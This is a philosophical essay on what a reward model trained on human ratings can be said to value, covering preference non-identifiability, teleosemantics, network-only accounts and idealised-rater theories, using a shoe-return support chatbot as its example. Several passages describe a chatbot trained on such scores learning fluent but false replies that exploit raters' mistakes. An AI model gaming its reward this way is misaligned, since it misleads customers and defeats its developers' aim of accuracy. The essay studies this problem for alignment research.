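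A behaviour-matcher could accept this and stop talking about correctness. *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* proposes something similar for language, replacing standards of correct use with agreement between speakers' dispositions or, for an isolated speaker, stability over time. A reward model's scores would then agree with its raters' choices to some degree, and there would be no further question of whether the scores were right. This position is consistent and fits with calling the model a vibe check. The company could still object to wrong deadlines on its own behalf, but it could no longer call them errors on the grounds that its raters really valued accuracy.

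### Behaviour as the product of a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, which appeared at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference in 2018, that even knowing everything raters would choose in every situation would not reveal what they value. The paper is about inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer what people want from what they do. Rating is also something people do, so the argument applies to reward models with little change.

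They treat behaviour as the joint product of two things. One is a reward function R, which represents what the person wants. The other is a planner p, which turns wants into actions and includes all the person's reasoning, biases and mistakes. If π stands for the person's behaviour in every possible situation, then

p(R) = π.

An observer can learn π but cannot identify the planner p or the reward function R separately, just as someone told that two whole numbers multiply to 12 cannot tell whether they are 3 and 4 or 2 and 6. The ambiguity is worse here because any R fits the observed behaviour when paired with a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour regardless.

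Some pairs of planner and reward fit everything a person does even though they look absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann list three "degenerate" pairs, along with a reversed version of whichever pair seems sensible.

| Planner | Reward | What the pair implies about raters |
|---|---|---|
| Produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward | Zero for everything | They value nothing and choose as they do anyway |
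| Always takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They value making exactly the choices they make, and never err |
| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They always make the choice they like least |
| The sensible planner, altered to pursue the opposite of any reward | The sensible reward with its sign reversed | They want the opposite of what they seem to want, and reliably fail to get it |

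The pair in the second row is close to the behaviour-matching view. It derives the reward directly from the choices, so no choice can count as a mistake. The Bradley–Terry model allows for random mistakes, but it too treats any consistent pattern in the choices as part of what the raters value.

Simplicity gives little reason to exclude these pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates it, a standard way of making Occam's razor precise. Suppose the program for the simplest pair that fits the behaviour is a million bits long. A slightly longer program can apply that pair's planner to its reward to generate the behaviour π. A few more instructions turn π into a planner that always outputs π, and a few more attach a reward of zero. If each of these three steps adds 100 bits, the first pair in the table needs at most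 1,000,300 bits, which makes it almost as simple as the simplest pair. The next two pairs are just as easy to build from π, and the reversed pair needs only the extra instructions for two minus signs.

The result depends on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the sensible pair takes one character to write and every other pair takes a great many. Armstrong and Mindermann assume a reasonable language, one that can express the simple steps in short programs. They also consider measures that count a program's running time as well as its length, and find that these do not help much. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally complex does not help either, because a degenerate pair can use one trick in some situations and another in the rest.

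They conjecture that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones, and support this with informal arguments rather than a proof. A sensible pair has to specify exactly how biased people are, for instance how much an irrelevant number changes what they will pay for chocolate, and why it changes what they will pay for wine by less. People from different cultures also explain the same behaviour differently, which suggests that judging what is sensible adds information that the behaviour does not contain. The result about the reversed pair does not depend on the conjecture, because the reversed pair is always about as complex as the sensible one.

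The reversal is easy to see in the formula for ratings. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe a common generalisation of it, Boltzmann rationality, in which the probability of a choice is proportional to e^(β × utility) and β measures how rational the chooser is. For two replies this gives

P(A preferred to B) = σ(β × (r(A) − r(B))).

If A is one unit more accurate than B, raters with β = 1 who value accuracy will choose A with probability σ(1) = 0.731. Raters with β = −1 who value inaccuracy will choose A with probability σ((−1) × (−1)), which is also 0.731. Reward-model training excludes the second kind by fixing β at 1 before anyone collects a rating. That is surely the right decision, but ratings can't justify it, because both kinds of rater make the same choices with the same probabilities.

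### A fluent but false reply

Minimising accuracy would be a strange thing for raters to want. The same ambiguity also arises between two explanations that are both quite ordinary.

Suppose a customer asks how long she has to return a pair of shoes. One reply is clumsy but gives the correct deadline of 14 days, while the other is fluent but gives 30 days. The clumsy reply scores 1 for accuracy and 0 for fluency, and the fluent reply scores 0 for accuracy and 1 for fluency. The raters, who have not looked up the policy, choose the fluent reply 73 times in 100.

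Perhaps the raters value only accuracy but misjudge it, because good prose makes a reply look well informed. If each unit of fluency makes a reply look two points more accurate than it is, the fluent reply looks like a 2 and the clumsy one like a 1, and that one-point gap predicts the 73 per cent. Or perhaps the raters judge both replies correctly and value fluency twice as much as accuracy. The fluent reply is then worth 2 to them and the clumsy one 1, which gives the same prediction.

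Both explanations use the expression

accuracy + 2 × fluency.

The same expression can describe either how replies look to people who care about accuracy or what replies are worth to people who see them clearly. Both explanations therefore predict the same choice for every pair of replies the company could show its raters under these conditions, so even a million more such ratings would not show which one is correct.

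The reward model learns to score the fluent reply one point higher whether the raters value fluency or accuracy. If they value fluency, the chatbot trained on those scores will give them what they want, but if they value accuracy, it will get better at exploiting their mistake. On the behaviour-matching view, these outcomes don't differ, because the model predicts the raters' choices equally well in both.

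The company could tell the raters about the 14-day policy and ask again. If they value accuracy and now judge it correctly, they will choose the clumsy reply 73 times in 100, whereas if they value fluency they will keep choosing the fluent one. A switch would be good evidence that they had misjudged the first time, and a sensible company would act on it.

But Armstrong and Mindermann's argument already covers this test, because π includes what people do both when informed and when uninformed. Someone could still claim that the raters value fluency and that the reminder made them feel obliged to choose the correct reply. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point about advertising, which can change what people buy by informing them or by manipulating them. The record of purchases does not show which it did. Anyone who says that the reminder removes an error, or that a manipulative advertisement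 causes one, is assuming something about what good judgement is. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and argue that people must share some of them, because people often agree about when others are being irrational.

Someone who holds this view might reply that it never needed to separate wants from mistakes. A company that only wants to predict choices needs π, and every pair in the table gives the same π. This is correct, and it limits what the theorem shows. However, a reward model gives each reply a single score, so if informed and uninformed raters choose differently, the company has to decide whose choices to train on. Being able to predict both doesn't settle that. The company also uses the scores to train a chatbot towards replies better than any its raters have seen. Armstrong and Mindermann mention a similar aim, outperforming humans, as a reason for learning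 a reward function instead of copying behaviour.

Facts other than behaviour might help. In another of their examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls his bet. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has one particular pair of cards. She may want to win money and think the odds favour her. Or she may be in love with Bob, want him to win, and infer from his confident play that he has those cards. Her rewards for winning and losing would be exactly opposite in the two cases, but she would call in both. If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to see whether it estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner. But the observer would still have to know that a variable labelled as an estimate of Bob's hand really was one.

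### Replies to the theorem

The most obvious objection is to the unproved conjecture. If people's brains contain something like goals and a process for pursuing them, the sensible pair might also be the shortest description of their behaviour. A similar construction would seem to be a problem for physics too, because someone could replace the laws of nature and the initial state of the universe with an empty set of laws and a complete list of events. Yet physicists do well by preferring simple laws.

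This is a fair criticism of the claim that sensible pairs are more complex, but it does not rule out the reversed pair. In physics, two minus signs that cancel make no difference to any prediction. But when a system is going to act on the reward alone, without the planner, reversing the sign turns help into harm. One can assume that people do not aim at the opposite of what they want. That assumption is very safe, but it is still a normative one, and it does not help distinguish between the two explanations of the fluent reply.

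Other researchers have tried to learn people's biases and preferences together. Shah and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2019, to avoid relying on a list of known biases that might leave out important ones. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues conclude that Armstrong and Mindermann's difficulty remains, because without some constraint on the errors people make, the system may learn the wrong ones. They favour models in which people make good use of limited time and computing power, so that many apparent biases become sensible shortcuts. Such models would narrow the range of planners considerably. If a hurried rater chose the fluent reply in four seconds, that could then count as a reasonable guess about accuracy, although someone would still have to assume that the rater was trying to judge accuracy.

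*Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) gives a similar mathematical result for observing an agent that is still learning to act well. If the observer assumes only that the agent's average shortfall against the best fixed strategy shrinks towards zero, the observer can generally infer the preferred action in each situation, but not how the other actions compare. Under a stronger assumption such as Boltzmann rationality, the observer can estimate the whole reward function, with an error that depends on how often the agent visits each situation. As with the Bradley–Terry model, the extra information comes from the assumed link between what the agent wants and how often it errs.

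## The view that training history or the trained network fixes the values

Even a complete record of what raters would choose does not settle what they want. Developers can still trace how training changed a reward model's network and examine its final weights without knowing what the raters want. On the selection-history view, the model values whatever training reinforced it for tracking, while on the network-only view, it values whatever the finished network computes, and the ratings matter only because they helped produce that network.

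### The frog and the fly

The selection-history view comes from a theory of biological minds that philosophers usually explain with the example of a frog. In the simplified version in Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the frog's eye feeds a set of nerve cells, one for each place the tongue can reach. When a fly passes one of these places, the cell for it fires and the tongue shoots out. The same happens if someone dangles a black pellet there on a fine wire. The firing correlates with flies, food, small dark things and a pattern of light on the retina, so it is not obvious which of these it represents.

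Teleosemantics is a family of theories that explain content by function, and the function of this mechanism depends on why frogs have it. Earlier frogs that had it caught flies, ate them and left more offspring, so its function is to catch flies. The firing represents a fly because its correlation with flies explains how the mechanism performs that function. When the frog snaps at a pellet, the cell behaves as it always does, but it wrongly represents the pellet as a fly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* notes that these theories treat such functional norms as descriptive. For example, to say that a heart is supposed to pump blood is to state a fact about why animals have hearts.

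Learning can create functions too. Shea says that a system has the function of producing an outcome if it does so reliably in varied conditions, and if this is explained by natural selection, learning from feedback, the outcome's contribution to the organism's survival, or deliberate design. *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (Butlin 2022) applies this idea to neural networks, because training preserves combinations of weights that have the right effects and modifies the rest.

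Something can last because of its effects without having a function. A leak in a gas hose may last because the gas poisons anyone who tries to repair it, but leaking is not what the hose is for. Butlin thinks training is a better candidate for a source of functions because, like natural selection, it can build complex adaptations, and because learning algorithms themselves have functions. Mutations are random, while training moves the weights towards lower loss. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter to the theory, since both processes give a clear sense of a goal.

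### What training selected the scores for

Shea and Butlin do not discuss reward models, but their accounts extend easily to them. On these accounts, the ratings would matter because they shaped the network, regardless of what they may show about the raters. A rating that the company collected but never used in training would contribute nothing to the model's values.

The view gives a good reason to reject the suggestion that a reward model values accuracy on topics raters have seen and inaccuracy on the rest. Shea considers a similar suggestion about the frog, that its cell represents a fly close enough for light to have travelled between the two. Every fly that any frog ever caught met this condition. But selection is a causal process, and nobody explaining why flies kept frogs alive would mention the condition about light. Similarly, if raters preferred accurate replies because they were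 accurate, the explanation doesn't need to mention which topics the raters had seen.

Accuracy and length are harder to separate, because training rewarded them together. Each rating changes a weight in proportion to how much the two replies differ on that feature. In all three of the company's comparisons, the replies differ by one unit on both features, so the accuracy and length weights always change by the same amount. Suppose the company stops training when the weights add up to one. The table shows how three networks with different starting weights would then compare reply A (accuracy 2, length 1) with reply B (accuracy 1, length 3).

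| Starting weights (accuracy, length) | Final weights (accuracy, length) | Score of A minus score of B | Predicted chance that a rater prefers A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.5 | 0.378 |
| 0, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.8 | −1.4 | 0.198 |
| 0.6, 0 | 0.8, 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.599 |

The final networks fit the three ratings equally well but disagree about A and B, entirely because of their starting weights. The ratings did not select for accuracy over length or the reverse. Christian and colleagues report that base models also influence the scores of real reward models.

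The philosopher Jerry Fodor made this objection about the frog. He argued that if flies and small black things always coincided in the frog's history, natural selection could not have favoured catching one over catching the other. Shea replies that two properties can always occur together even though only one of them causes the outcome. Frogs survived because what they caught was nutritious, not because it was small and black. Perhaps accuracy likewise caused the raters' choices, and length only accompanied it.

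Facts about digestion show which property mattered in the frog's case. For the reward model, the corresponding facts would be the raters' reasons for their choices, but the training algorithm receives only a record of which reply they chose. It makes the same change to the weights whatever their reasons were. Tracing the history back to those reasons may show that accuracy explains the choices, but the view then depends on the raters' minds again.

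Alternatively, one could look no further than the record of raters' choices and say that training selected the scores for agreeing with those choices. A high score then represents a reply as one that raters would choose. Shea's own rule seems to favour this answer. He picks the correlation that most directly explains how a system performs its function, and accuracy helps a score agree with raters only because raters tend to choose accurate replies. But this view is close to behaviour-matching and has the same trouble with mistakes that all the raters share. It also makes the score a prediction of people's choices, and one can predict a choice without valuing what was chosen.

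### Whether a detector of length can represent accuracy

A reward model usually has no copy of the company's refund policy, so it may have to rely on signs of accuracy, and length may be one of them. Shea describes a rainforest frog that spawns in small pools of water, almost all of which lie inside pitcher plants. The frog finds the pools by the sight and smell of the plants. Shea thinks it still represents water, because its spawning succeeds if there is water, whether or not there is a plant. By the same reasoning, a network that responds only to length could represent accuracy, provided that accuracy is what made its earlier scores successful. A high score for a long, wrong reply would then be an error.

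Karen Neander, another defender of teleosemantics, ties content to what an animal can tell apart. On her account, a toad's cells represent small, dark, moving things, so a toad that snaps at a pellet has not misrepresented anything. By the same reasoning, a network that could not tell a right deadline from a wrong one would not value accuracy. Shea objects that the contents Neander assigns explain failure badly. If a toad moves to a place full of small dark things that are not flies, it goes hungry, and the obvious explanation is that it keeps mistaking them for food.

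More varied training can make content more precise. In one of Shea's examples, an animal learns to pick the more numerous of two collections, using many kinds of object. Within any one kind, the more numerous collection tends to have the larger total surface area, but only number explains the animal's success across all of them. The company could likewise train on pairs in which the more accurate reply is shorter. That could make the next reward model's values more precise, but it would not show what the existing one values.

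Shea also accepts some indeterminacy. He thinks there may be no fact about whether the frog's cell represents a fly or a flying nutritious object, and that we shouldn't expect more precision from so simple a system. This is easier to accept for the frog than for a reward model, because nearly every fly the frog meets is nutritious, but many long replies are wrong. A chatbot that learns from the model's scores may learn to write those wrong replies. PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content* lists indeterminate functions as the main objection to such theories. In *Beyond Black Dots and Nutritious Things*, Artiga argues that existing accounts cannot answer this objection and offers a new version of teleosemantics meant to answer it.

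In another variant, as Rosa Cao describes it, a trait's function is whatever the trait is under selection pressure to do now, rather than what it was selected for in the past, and the idea extends to learning. If the company were still training its model and its raters would reject long, wrong replies, the pressure would favour accuracy even though the first three ratings did not. But developers usually fix the weights before they use a reward model, and after that ratings put no pressure on it.

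### The finished network

The best reason to ignore history is that the chatbot is trained on scores that depend only on the finished network and the text it receives. Suppose a file of random numbers happened to match the company's reward model exactly. A chatbot trained on the file's scores would turn out the same, but the file would value nothing according to the selection-history view. Philosophers discuss a similar case, swampman, a perfect copy of a living adult that emerges from a swamp by chance. Butlin accepts that swampman would not immediately be an agent. Someone who wants to know how a chatbot will turn out has little reason to accept the parallel conclusion that the file values nothing.

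The network-only view also removes the ambiguity between accuracy and length in the simple case, because the network's weights on the two features, such as 0.8 and 0.2, show which counts for more. In a real network, researchers have to find the features first. Goldstein and Levinstein describe how Li and colleagues did this with a language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, with no description of the rules or the board. The researchers trained probes, small separate classifiers that receive only the model's internal activity, to classify each square as black, white or blank. The probes were wrong 1.7 per cent of the time. Since a probe might pick up information that the model never uses, the researchers also edited the internal activity to alter a square, and the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

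The company could train one probe for accuracy and one for length, edit each feature and see how the score changed. But it would need replies that someone had labelled as accurate. If all of those replies were also long, the accuracy probe might be detecting length.

The search might also find something that is neither accuracy nor length. In *AI with Alien Content and Alien Metasemantics*, Cappelen and Dever imagine a system that looks for the cause of falling lifespans and points to some hospital patients, a flock of migratory birds and a recent high-pressure system. It may have found a category that people have no word for. Similarly, a reward model could favour a kind of reply that includes most of the accurate replies and some that are not accurate, and that nobody would think to test for.

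The network-only view attributes too many values to the reward model. It implies that the model values one reply more than another even when they answer different prompts. In the ideal case, such comparisons don't affect the chatbot trained on the scores. The argument for the view rests on what the scores do, so it gives no reason to count these comparisons among the model's values.

The view must also explain why the scores are values at all. Cappelen and Dever think that the facts that fix an AI system's contents could be very unlike those that fix ours. For GPT-3, an early large language model, they suggest that these facts might include how Common Crawl, an archive that supplied much of its training text, extracts and stores web pages. But they also set a limit. In their example, Alex claims that the positions of the quartz crystals in his pet rock make it say that it is snowing. Alex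 must explain how crystals could give a rock anything to say. A defender of the network-only view can answer that the scores are values because developers use them to make some replies more likely than others. This is reasonable, but it appeals to what people do with the network as well as to what the network computes.

### Whether the network can be wrong

On the network-only view, a high score for a reply with the wrong refund deadline cannot be a mistake, because the score helps define the model's values. A defender of this view can accept this, as a behaviour-matcher can, and give up the claim that the model has failed by its own standard.

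A defender of that claim could identify the values with the main pattern in the scores and treat departures from it as errors. If a model scored replies by accuracy except when they contained some odd string of characters, most people would call the exceptions glitches. However, a longer formula that mentions the string fits every score, so the defender needs a reason to prefer the shorter formula based on accuracy alone. Appeals to simplicity or naturalness face the same difficulties here as they did with raters.

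A more promising view seems to be that a network can misjudge the things it values. For example, it may contain a feature that detects accuracy and raises the score, and this feature may have responded wrongly to a fluent reply. But the expression accuracy + 2 × fluency is as ambiguous inside a network as it was for raters. Calling the feature an accuracy detector that misfired assumes that its job is to detect accuracy. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, argues more generally that causal roles leave no room for malfunction, because a component that does something unexpected just has a different causal role.

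The abstract proposes that "deployment functions", rather than training history, supply the missing standard. A system has these functions because people design, deploy or use it for some purpose. A chatbot that a company deploys to answer factual questions has the function of answering them, even if its training only taught it to predict the next word. Each part's function is whatever it does that contributes to that purpose, and nobody needs to know what that is. For example, ancient Roman concrete resists seawater because certain minerals in it form plate-like structures. On the abstract's account, forming those structures was the minerals' function, even though the Romans knew nothing about it.

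On this view, the support company's reward model malfunctions when it gives a wrong deadline a high score, even if training rewarded length just as much as accuracy, because the company uses the model to make a chatbot accurate. The drawback is that the model's values then depend on who uses it. If another company used the same model to encourage long replies, the same score would be correct. The view also makes it hard to discover that a model has values its user doesn't want, because any score that suggests such values counts as a malfunction.

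Cappelen and Dever suggest choosing between theories like these by asking what purpose it serves to attribute content to a system. An engineer who wants to predict how a chatbot will turn out needs to know what the finished network computes, while an engineer investigating why training went wrong needs its history. For a manager deciding whether to withdraw a model, its intended use probably matters most. Cappelen and Dever argue in their abstract that researchers who study the insides of AI models mostly want to predict failures and improve performance at current tasks, so use suits their work better than history does. Such interests may affect biological cases too. In a review that Shea answered, the philosopher Frances Egan objected that his account of content contains an unrecognised pragmatic element.

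### Whether a reward model is an agent

The worry that a reward model cannot be wrong about its own values applies only if it has values. Butlin's paper gives a reason to doubt that it does, arguing that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents but those trained by supervised learning are not.

In supervised learning, the feedback specifies the correct output for each input, and the system's output has no effect on which input comes next. For example, AlexNet, an image classifier, labels a picture, receives the correct label and moves on to another picture. In reinforcement learning, the system receives only a reward, and its actions change the situation it faces next. Butlin's example is a network that learned to play Atari games. It keeps an estimate Q of the total reward it can expect after taking an action a in a state s, and after each step it adjusts the estimate in the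 direction of

R + γ × Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a),

where R is the immediate reward, γ is a discount on later rewards, and s′ and a′ are the next state and the best action there. Suppose a move earns no points, so R is 0, but leads to a state where the best action is worth 10. If γ is 0.9 and the move's current estimate is 4, the expression equals 0 + 9 − 4 = 5, and the estimate rises. The network thus learns to make a move for the sake of what comes later. Butlin calls this sensitivity to instrumental value, and he thinks that having goals requires a learning process of this kind.

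Ordinary reward models fail Butlin's test. Each rating specifies which of two replies should score higher, and the model's scores don't affect which pair comes next. The loss for a pair depends only on the two current scores, not on anything that happens afterwards. Starting from a pretrained language model doesn't change this, because Butlin denies that language models trained only to predict the next word are agents. A reward model trained by reinforcement learning would need separate consideration.

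Butlin argues that a system can copy an agent's behaviour without being an agent. In his example, engineers use supervised learning to copy the behaviour of a system trained by reinforcement learning. The copy may act exactly like the original, but he denies that it is an agent, because its own learning process was not sensitive to instrumental value, even though instrumental value explains where its training examples came from. A reward model is related to its raters in much the same way, so Butlin's argument would answer a critic who says that it is an agent because it reproduces the choices of agents. Anyone who thinks that only the present network matters will reject this argument, since it makes agency depend on history.

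The chatbot is a better candidate for being an agent than the reward model that trained it. Butlin says that a language model can produce one word for the sake of later ones only if its outputs affected its later inputs during training and it had a way to evaluate whole sequences. When developers train a chatbot on a reward model's scores, each word the chatbot writes becomes part of its next input, and the reward model evaluates the complete reply. But if developers treat the whole reply as a single action, the task looks more like a bandit problem, in which actions earn rewards without changing the situation. Butlin does not generally count systems that solve bandit problems as agents.

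If Butlin is right, the features of an ordinary reward model can still have functions, just as a heart has a function without having goals. Goldstein and Levinstein likewise think that language models represent the world, but that having beliefs and desires also requires dispositions to act. So a reward model might represent accuracy without wanting it, and express values only in a derivative sense, as a shop's price list does. The list has no desires, but it can still give the wrong price for bread, and we find the mistake by checking what the shop has decided to charge.

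## The view that an idealised rater fixes the values

The support company could check its reward model's scores against what its raters would say if they were better placed to judge. On the idealised-rater view, this hypothetical judgement determines what the model values, so a score that conflicts with it is an error, even if the score matches the choice of every rater the company has ever hired.

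This view explains how all the raters can make the same mistake. If nearly everyone picks a fluent reply with the wrong refund deadline, they are still wrong because they would have picked differently had they known the deadline. But the view ties a reward model's values less closely to what its network does. A model whose scores reward fluency could count as valuing accuracy, although a chatbot trained on those scores would become fluent and not accurate. The company could therefore use the view to judge the scores, but it would still have to study the network to predict how the chatbot will behave.

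Philosophers developed the idea as a general theory of value. In *Dispositional theories of value*, first published in 1989, David Lewis (2009) defines values as the things we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He then asks what attitude valuing is, what category of things it applies to, what conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the equivalence holds necessarily. A company that designs a rating task answers the first two questions by treating valuing as choosing and replies as the things valued. It doesn't say whether "we" are the raters, the customers or the public, or what conditions would be ideal. Proposed answers to that last question differ greatly in how much they require of the rater.

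### The informed rater

On the least demanding version of this view, an ideal rater is one who has checked the facts. In the earlier example, a customer asks how long she has to return her shoes. The raters have not looked up the policy, and 73 in 100 choose the fluent reply that says 30 days over the clumsy one that correctly says 14. Those choices put the fluent reply one point ahead. If only 27 in 100 would choose it after reading the policy, it should be one point behind on the idealised-rater view, and a reward model that has learned to put it one point ahead is wrong by two points.

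The idea of an informed rater comes from full-information accounts of well-being, which say that what is good for a person depends on what she would want if she knew what her options were really like. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, traces these accounts to John Stuart Mill's test, in which people who have tried two things say which they prefer, and lists Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt and Peter Railton among many later defenders. Sidgwick wanted the person to have a perfect forecast of each option, "emotional as well as intellectual". Railton asked what someone would want himself to want if he considered his situation with full and vivid information and made no errors in reasoning. Rosati (1995) calls theories of this kind "Ideal Advisor" accounts.

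Loeb (1995) finds two intuitions behind full-information theories of a person's good: that nothing can be good for her unless it could motivate her, and that motives formed with accurate information are better than motives formed without it. The informed rater satisfies both, because the choice is still hers and no longer depends on a false belief about the policy.

Paul Christiano, the first author of the 2017 work on simulated robots, had already proposed something similar for AI in 2014. He imagined an agent, Arthur, who estimates how highly a human overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action after considering it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano called such agents approval-directed. Unlike an ordinary reward model, which learns to predict ratings that people give in practice, Arthur predicts ratings that Hugh may never give. In *Abstract approval-direction*,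 Christiano asks how good the operator would consider an action "upon reflection", and notes that a formal version would have to define both "the operator" and "upon reflection".

One of his examples shows that the idealised rater's scores must reflect how much better one action is than another, not just which is best. Arthur must choose between a detour and a bridge that he thinks has a 1 per cent chance of collapsing. He believes that Hugh knows whether it will collapse. If Hugh would give the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. Suppose Hugh would instead give 1 to a safe crossing, 0.995 to the detour and 0 to a collapse. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, but the detour's is now higher, so Arthur takes the detour. A company that wanted to train on informed judgements would likewise need to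 know how much worse a wrong deadline is than a clumsy sentence.

### The coherent rater

An informed rater can still contradict herself. The imaginary raters in the earlier example preferred a brief reply to a detailed one, the detailed reply to a friendly one, and the friendly reply to the brief one. They could know everything about the three replies and still choose this way. A coherent rater has removed such contradictions from her preferences.

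To remove this one, the raters need to reverse only one of the three preferences, but coherence doesn't determine which.

| Preference the raters give up | Resulting order, best first |
|---|---|
| Friendly over brief | Brief, detailed, friendly |
| Brief over detailed | Detailed, friendly, brief |
| Detailed over friendly | Friendly, brief, detailed |

Each reply comes first in one of the three orders. The company can settle the matter by showing raters the cycle and asking what they would change. Most of them might give up their preference for the friendly reply over the brief one. But they might instead give up whichever preference the company mentions last, and then the company would have to choose a procedure and defend it.

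In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith required more coherence than this. As he recalls in *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), a person's basic desires had to be suitably general and belong to a set that was as coherent and unified as possible. By this standard, a rater who wanted precise deadlines for shoes and vague ones for coats, with no reason for the difference, would have desires that needed correcting.

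The best-known proposal of this type for AI is coherent extrapolated volition, which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, described in 2004. He suggested that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more the people they wished they were. It should act only where these extrapolated wishes agree. His proposal therefore requires both information and coherence, including coherence between people as well as within each person. It also considers the wishes of all humanity, whereas a reward model might have only forty raters.

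### The reasonable rater

Suppose a customer writes to the company in poor English. One reply answers her question correctly. The other gives the same answer and adds a joke about her spelling. The raters know all the facts and their choices are perfectly consistent, and 73 in 100 choose the reply with the joke because they find it funny. More information or coherence need not change their minds. Anyone who thinks they chose badly must be comparing them with a rater who gives the customer's humiliation the weight it deserves. A reasonable rater is one who responds correctly to the reasons for and against each reply.

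Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, makes the same point in discussing what AI systems in general should aim at. One option he considers is doing what a person would want if she were informed and instrumentally rational, meaning good at choosing means to her ends. He says this applies a "corrective lens" to the preferences people actually show. But he also cites David Hume's view that full information and instrumental rationality are compatible with any end, including harming others. Kant, Derek Parfit and Amartya Sen thought that reason applies to ends too. On their view, someone who devotes her life to counting blades of grass, at the expense of her health and friendships, is irrational even if she pursues that end effectively. Gabriel calls this conception of rationality contested and indeterminate, and suggests aiming at something people disagree about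 less.

Informed and coherent raters also differ from reasonable ones in how the company could find out what they would choose. To learn about informed raters, it can give people the policy and count their choices. To learn about coherent raters, it can show people their contradictions and count again. Even if it never runs these tests, it can describe them in advance, so claims about informed and coherent raters are predictions about behaviour. The company cannot describe a test for reasonable raters in the same way. After an hour's training in courtesy, most of its raters might reject the joke, but the company would need its own view of how much the humiliation matters to judge whether the training had helped them weigh the reasons correctly or had only made them timid.

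The law has used a standard like this for nearly two centuries. In *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), a man built a haystack near his neighbour's cottages and ignored warnings that it might catch fire. When it did, he argued that he had acted on his own best judgement, but the court held him to the standard of a person of ordinary prudence. Courts do not always decide what ordinary prudence requires by observing what most people do. In the *T. J. Hooper* case of 1932, an American appeals court blamed the owners of two tugboats for not having working radios to receive storm warnings, even though few tug companies supplied them. Judge Learned Hand wrote that a whole trade could lag behind what prudence required, much as all the raters could share a mistake.

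Some lawyers want to apply the reasonable-person standard to AI. Ryan Abbott proposed in 2018 that when a computer does a job a person used to do and causes an accident, a court should ask whether a reasonable person would have acted as the computer did. He was concerned with who pays for accidents, not with training, but a company could borrow the idea by telling raters to choose the reply a reasonable support agent would send. The raters would then act rather like a jury, and their choices would be evidence of what is reasonable but wouldn't settle it.

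### Better because she prefers it, or preferred because it is better

In Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*, Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. We can likewise ask, in the case of the shoes, whether the idealised rater prefers the 14-day reply because it is better, or whether it is better because she prefers it.

If the idealised rater prefers a reply because it is better, she reliably recognises better replies, but something other than her preference makes them better. The view would then fail to explain what makes a reply better, which it was supposed to do. If the reply is better because she prefers it, her preference does fix the values, but it is hard to see why she needs to be ideal.

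David Enoch pressed this point in *Why Idealize?* (2005), which Sobel discusses at length. In Enoch's example, people replace a watch's battery because they want the watch to show the right time, which does not depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, a weak battery could not make the watch wrong. By the same reasoning, if raters' choices determined which replies were better, the company would have no reason to give the raters the policy first. Enoch suspects that people idealise because they don't like the answers that actual choices give. He exempts theories that openly propose to replace a confused everyday idea of value with a new one.

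Sobel answers that a preference has an object, and that a misinformed person has a false picture of it. A woman may long to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they are incompatible. In Sobel's view, there is a sense in which she doesn't want that marriage, because she is attracted to the marriage she imagines. He compares idealising to a careful ice-cream tasting, in which the organisers clean the tasters' palates between flavours and vary the order so that each taster gets an accurate impression of each flavour. The organisers need no opinion about which flavour ought to win. So idealisation must get some independent facts right, but only facts about what the options are like, not about which is better.

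This argument seems good when raters lack information. A rater who picks the 30-day reply because she thinks the deadline is 30 days is trying to pick a reply that is both fluent and correct, and the company did not offer her one. But the argument does not extend to the other kinds of idealisation. The raters who chose the joke knew what they were choosing, and so did those whose preferences formed a cycle. The company has a practical reason to want coherent preferences, since no set of scores can represent a cycle, but that reason comes from how scores work rather than from what the raters value.

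Sobel's theory is also limited when applied to ratings, because it concerns what is good for the person who has the preferences. Tasters have an obvious authority over which ice cream they like, but raters judge replies to someone else. Even if informed raters all like a reply, the company needs some reason to think that their liking it settles whether it was good for the customer.

### When ideal conditions change the rater or the case

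Giving a rater full information tends to take away her ability to experience things as a less informed person would. Sobel argued against full-information accounts in 1994, and one of his examples was first kisses. To compare all the first kisses she might have had, a person would have to experience each of them as someone who had never kissed anyone, which is impossible after the first one. Similarly, a rater who knows the returns policy by heart can see at once that a reply is correct, but she is a poor judge of whether it would be clear to a customer who has never read the policy.

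Gwern's post on this argument, *Against utilitarianism*, divides the possible judges into a "serial" agent, who lives through one life after another and remembers them all, and an "amnesia" agent, who forgets. The rater faces much the same choice. If she remembers each reply, what she learns from one affects how she reads the next, so the order matters. If she forgets, she reads each reply afresh, but her separate verdicts may conflict, and someone has to combine them.

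Gwern thinks the argument proves too much, because it assumes that an ideal judge must never make a mistake. Without that assumption, a judge with slightly imperfect memories of each life can still be good enough. He cites a thesis by Stephen Campbell defending rankings that are accurate but not perfectly precise. A commenter on the post suggests instead that if some well-informed versions of a person would recommend one life and others would recommend another, the two lives may be incomparable, just as some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald.

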